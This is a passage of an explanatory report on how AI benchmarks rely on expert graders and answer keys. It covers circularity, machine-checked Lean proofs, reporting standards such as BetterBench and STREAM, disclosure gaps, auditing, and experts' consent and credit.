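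The greater danger is circularity. If a model helps correct an answer key that testers then use to grade similar models, scores may rise because the key has moved closer to those models' answers. Models also differ in how strictly they audit. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models checked the same 300 solutions to science problems for improper shortcuts. Two of them each flagged about 26% of the solutions, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. GPT-5.2 was also somewhat more lenient on its own solutions, flagging 35% of them and 42% of the others.

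Having a person approve a model's suggested labels gives less protection than it seems to. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers labelled the themes of conversations about health and city life. Those who saw a model's suggestions worked no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the suggestions. Using these labels as the answer key significantly raised the model's measured performance.

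Seeing a model's suggestions can sway even experts. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' labels matched a model's 44% of the time when they worked alone and 72% when they saw its suggestions. Some of the increase could come from good suggestions that the experts would otherwise have missed. But a tester who used the labels made with suggestions as an answer key would be grading the model partly against its own output.

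*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in AI assessments of teaching videos to test whether experts would notice them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings about as often after a planted error (21%) as after a correct assessment (17%).

Testers can reduce circularity by having experts record their own answers before they see the model's, and by using an auditor from a different company than the models being tested. They can also plant errors to check how closely reviewers are reading. These precautions don't help when the experts and every company's models have learned the same mistake.

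### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, a program can sometimes check answers in place of an expert. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program checks that each step follows from the previous ones. The result therefore doesn't depend on a grader's severity, tiredness or opinion of AI.

Epoch AI uses this approach in a FrontierMath test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models' proofs go through Comparator, a checker designed to withstand deliberate cheating. The formal statement of each problem then serves as the answer key, and someone still has to check that it matches what Erdős meant.

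It is easy to make mistakes when translating a mathematical statement into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Anyone who writes "a − b + b = a" for natural numbers with ordinary arithmetic in mind has written a false statement, because 2 − 3 + 3 equals 3. Similarly, leaving out a condition can turn a famous open problem into a trivial one. The checker would accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

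Fifty of the 68 problems already had formal versions, and Epoch AI had a model write the other 18. They passed an initial review, but Epoch AI acknowledges that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. It is seeking specialists to check them. Experts have much less to check than before, since a statement may take a few lines and its proof thousands, but a mistake in the statement affects every model that attempts the problem. The method also requires questions that can be stated formally, which excludes most of the medical and psychological judgements that experts find hardest to agree on.

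## What should be reported about the experts, and what is reported?

A panel of psychiatrists can't be rerun the way a proof checker can. When a test depends on experts, readers therefore have to rely on what its makers report about them, which is often very little.

### What the standards ask for

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* are the main US guide for people who build tests. When the case for a test rests partly on expert judgement, the 2014 edition calls for a description of how the test's makers chose the experts, what qualifications, training and instructions the experts had, whether they judged independently, and how closely they agreed. WestEd's *Framework for Collecting Evidence for Test Validation* (2020), which draws on that edition, requires documentation for each item as well as for the whole test. Documentation for each item would have helped readers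 of the women's health benchmark whose panel included orthopaedic surgeons, because a list of the panel's qualifications doesn't show who wrote the answers on fertility.

An earlier edition of the *Standards* also said that test-makers should document their reasons for the weights given to items and how they developed, reviewed and assigned them, according to the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003). In 2026 AERA and NCME, two of the professional associations behind the *Standards*, were asking members to comment on a revision that includes the chapters on scoring and documentation.

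AI researchers have also written their own forms. Shimorina and Belz designed *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) to record any single experiment in which people assess a language system's output. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of the datasheet's questions, which cover the evaluators' background and training, what they see while they work, and how freely they can set their own pace. Researchers can answer most of the questions before a study begins, so a completed form also lets readers check whether the plan changed.

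Other reporting forms cover some of the same information. Datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, record who collected the data and how much they were paid. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in the same year, describe the annotators' demographic background. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 guideline for medical research with language models, covers the assessors' qualifications, the instructions they received and how closely they agreed with each other.

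Two newer standards deal with AI tests specifically. For *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) chose 46 criteria for a good benchmark after reviewing the literature and interviewing more than 20 policymakers, developers and researchers. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out 28 criteria for the reports that AI companies publish with new models, and covers tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Each STREAM criterion has a minimum level and a higher level for full credit.

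The table compares these two with the checklist that Reuel, Hardy and colleagues completed for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

| Information about the experts | BetterBench | STREAM, for people who grade answers | NeurIPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | No separate item | Needed for full credit | No separate item |
| Qualifications | A co-author's background in the field is enough | Required, with affiliations | No separate item |
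| Instructions | No separate item | Brief description | Full text |
| Agreement | No separate item | General statement; a statistic for full credit | No separate item |
| Pay | No separate item | Only in a sample answer | Hourly wage and total |
| Conflicts of interest | No separate item | Only in a sample answer | No separate item |

None of the three requires a statement of the experts' conflicts of interest. STREAM comes closest, since it requires graders' affiliations and an account of any part the model's developer played in creating the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) for an international network of government evaluators, includes conflicts of interest and the evaluator's relationship to the developer in the minimum that every evaluator should disclose.

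A benchmark can meet some of these criteria while reporting little about its experts. BetterBench gives 0, 5, 10 or 15 points for each criterion, and a benchmark earns all 15 for involving experts if one co-author has a professional or academic background in the field. The benchmark's paper doesn't have to say what that person did. A benchmark that relies entirely on human graders gets 0 on a separate criterion for automatic scoring, because human grading is costly and can introduce bias. GDPval, which uses professional graders, would therefore get 0 on that criterion if OpenAI had not also built an automated grader.

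STREAM's minimum for agreement is similarly easy to meet, because a report only has to state whether agreement was high. It could truthfully do so if a high percentage of the graders' verdicts matched, even if their kappa was low. McCaslin and colleagues also stress that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can score well if its makers describe it fully.

### What researchers report

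Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, counted how often researchers disclose such details. They read 284 papers in which people assessed long generated texts, drawn from six computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. They checked each paper against 20 criteria and gave credit for any information, however brief.

Almost all the papers (98%) named the qualities the graders assessed, and 77% gave the number of graders. Only 46% reported agreement among the graders, 29% gave information about pay, and 11% said whether an ethics board had considered the study. The median paper met 7 of the 20 criteria, although Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to meet 15 or 16.

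Joint scoring can't explain most of the missing agreement figures. Graders who settle every score together have no separate scores to compare, which may justify leaving agreement out of some papers. But only about 30% of the papers described any way of resolving disagreements, and 17% of those, or about 5% of all the papers, used a consensus process.

Half of the papers that gave any background on their graders, or roughly 35% of all 284, said they had used domain experts. Mei and colleagues accepted the researchers' own descriptions of who was an expert. Such descriptions call for caution, since nearly half of the papers in Díaz and Smith's review gave no explicit criteria for expertise. Researchers increasingly use human grades to check automated judges, but Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among the papers that did so.

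Benchmark papers have similar gaps. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search. A language model reduced these to 522, and 29 specialists in machine learning and language processing made the final selection and coded the papers.

Just over half of the benchmarks (53.4%) came with some evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. The standard was lenient, since an argument that a design captured users' intentions better could count as evidence. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or gave a measure of uncertainty when comparing results. The reviewers could see whether a medical benchmark came with evidence of validity, but most were probably not qualified to judge whether a physician would find it convincing. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues left that judgement out of BetterBench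 because it would require experts in each field.

Human baselines, which show how well people do on the same test, are also often missing. Bean and colleagues found them in 32.4% of benchmarks. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 benchmark reports for models that process both images and text, using a language model to find the relevant passages and a researcher to verify them. Of these reports, 49 had a human baseline and 47 gave a score. Only one stated a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a low human score on a question about a small detail in a picture reflects a poor screen or a short time limit.

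Reuel, Hardy and colleagues assessed 24 benchmarks. On average, the benchmarks scored 10.8 out of 15 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation, which includes whether others can run the code. At least two of the researchers scored each benchmark separately and then agreed on a final score. Benchmarks scored poorly on reporting statistical significance, averaging 5.62.

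The design average is a poor measure of the use of experts because it averages 14 equally weighted criteria. A benchmark that involved no experts but fully met the other 13 criteria would still score 13.9, well above the 10 points that Reuel, Hardy and colleagues consider reasonably good.

Public databases contain even less detail than papers. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined information on 635 benchmarks and found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of the expected documentation. Software extracted much of this information from papers and online catalogues, so some gaps may be details it missed. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result.

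### What AI companies report

AI companies describe many of their safety tests only in the reports they publish with new models. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, which they had helped to write, to three reports from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers judged each criterion separately before all three discussed it. They then invited the companies to object.

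OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. No report included an example question. The companies' reporting may have improved since then, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

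All three reports used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts but no confidence intervals, while Google gave confidence intervals but no expert scores. Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results, but those experts had taken a harder version of the test, in which they had to find every correct option. Gemini only had to choose one, so the comparison favours Gemini.

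The choice of version also affected comparisons between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the easier version. When the test's makers later used the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of virology.

### A minimal report

Most evaluators could cover the main gaps in a page. They would need to state:

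- who wrote and checked the questions and answer key, who graded the answers, and what qualified them
- how the evaluators found these people, and whether any of them work for the organisation running the test
- what instructions, training and background information the experts received, and whether they knew which system had written an answer
- how many experts judged each item, whether they worked separately, and how they settled disagreements
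- how far they agreed before any discussion, with the statistic and the number of answers it covers
- what they were paid, who funded the work, and what stake they had in the result
- what uses of their work they agreed to, and how they receive credit

Reviews of benchmarks also depend on expert judgement, so the same list applies to them. The table shows what two of the reviews above report for each item, based on their main texts and BetterBench's completed NeurIPS checklist.

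| Field | BetterBench | Bean and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Authors of the study; individual qualifications blank | 29 specialists, matched to papers by area of expertise |
| Recruitment | Scorers were authors; blank for interviewees | Blank |
| Instructions and training | Published scoring guide; three authors first scored the same benchmark | Written coding scheme; training blank |
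| Judgements per item | At least two, then consensus | One main reviewer; 46 papers reviewed twice |
| Agreement before discussion | Blank | Average kappa of 0.524 |
| Pay and interests | Interviewees unpaid; scorers' interests blank | Funders listed; pay and reviewers' interests blank |
| Consent and credit | Interviewees took part voluntarily; scorers are authors | Blank |

The BetterBench scorers never needed a third reviewer to break a deadlock, but that doesn't show how often their first scores matched. Bean and colleagues' kappa of 0.524 is more informative, and it suggests that a second team might have coded some of the papers differently. Neither paper reports whether anyone reviewed a benchmark they had helped to build. This conflict of interest is likely because many specialists in evaluation also make tests.

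A report can fill in every field and still contain errors. Mei and colleagues use their own study in a model paragraph that shows how briefly researchers can report these details. The paragraph gives 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. For multiple-choice questions, the paragraph gives kappas of 0.25 to 0.3, while the methods section gives 0.46 to 0.52. The figures may come from different rounds of training. If researchers also published each grader's scores, readers could recalculate the agreement.

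### What evaluators can withhold

Experts have a right to some privacy. If a report gives the age, nationality and specialty of each member of a three-person panel, colleagues may recognise them and learn how each one scored every answer. STREAM lets evaluators omit details that would identify a grader. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues considered asking benchmark developers for positionality statements, in which researchers describe how their background may have influenced their work. They left the statements out of their scoring criteria to avoid pressuring people to reveal sensitive personal information.

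Evaluators can protect the experts' privacy by describing the panel as a group and publishing individual scores under code numbers. Readers then can't check whether, for example, the surgeons graded more strictly than the nurses, but an auditor with access to the full records could.

Some questions are too dangerous to publish because they contain details about weapons or cyberattacks. ISED recommends that evaluators share how they created and checked such questions, and perhaps some invented examples. Developers and trusted government bodies could receive more detail than the public. STREAM accepts an example with the sensitive parts blacked out. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any. Even a blacked-out example would have helped readers, who couldn't tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

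Evaluators also keep questions secret so that companies can't train models on them. ISED argues that holding back a few isn't enough, because a company could use the published ones to generate similar training material. It suggests that impartial organisations hold the secret questions and run the tests. This reason for secrecy applies to the questions and answers, but not to the experts' qualifications, pay or agreement.

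When secrecy is justified, a company following STREAM can give the withheld details to an independent auditor, such as a government AI safety institute, and include the auditor's statement in its report. The statement is most useful if it lists what the auditor checked. An auditor could confirm the experts' credentials, read their contracts, recalculate agreement from the original scores, and have new experts answer a random sample of the questions.

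Even a fairly small sample can be informative. If 5% of a large test's answer keys were wrong, a random sample of 60 questions would include at least one wrong key about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954). An auditor who finds no errors in such a sample therefore has good evidence that the error rate is below 5%, provided the new experts can recognise a wrong key.

The auditor also needs to know that the company hasn't changed the test. Before testing begins, the company can publish a hash, a short code calculated from the file of questions and answers. Any later change to the file would produce a different code. A hash doesn't stop a company from choosing a friendly auditor, so the auditor should also disclose who is paying for the work and whether the company can edit the findings.

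### Consent, credit and reuse

Experts can't give informed consent if they don't know who will use their work. For example, some mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath without knowing about OpenAI's role. People other than the experts may also need to consent, such as the lecturers whose consultations the teaching-chatbot team had hoped to record.

Ethics review covers only part of this. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues said their interviews needed no approval because they were gathering information, not doing research on human subjects. Much expert work on AI tests could fall under the same exemption, since a chemist who checks an answer key is not the subject of the study. But the chemist still has an interest in who owns the answers and what happens to them.

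Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused at least some material from earlier ones. A physician who wrote rubrics for HealthBench may be happy to help test a chatbot but object to another company using the same rubrics to train one. A licence that permits reuse doesn't show that the experts understood and accepted the uses it allows.

Evaluators could ask experts for separate permission to use their work in the original test, to publish it, to pass it to other organisations, and to train models on it. They also need to explain that withdrawal has limits, because an evaluator can delete an unpublished question but can't recall one that others have copied or that a company has used in training.

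Crediting experts can conflict with both their privacy and their independence. Co-authorship gave the question writers for Humanity's Last Exam public recognition but also an interest in the test's success. Co-authors sometimes grade answers too, as they did in 13% of the papers in Mei and colleagues' review that gave some background on their graders. Evaluators can reduce the conflict by naming experts in a statement of who did what, without making them responsible for the paper's conclusions. Experts who would rather stay anonymous could receive a private letter confirming their contribution.
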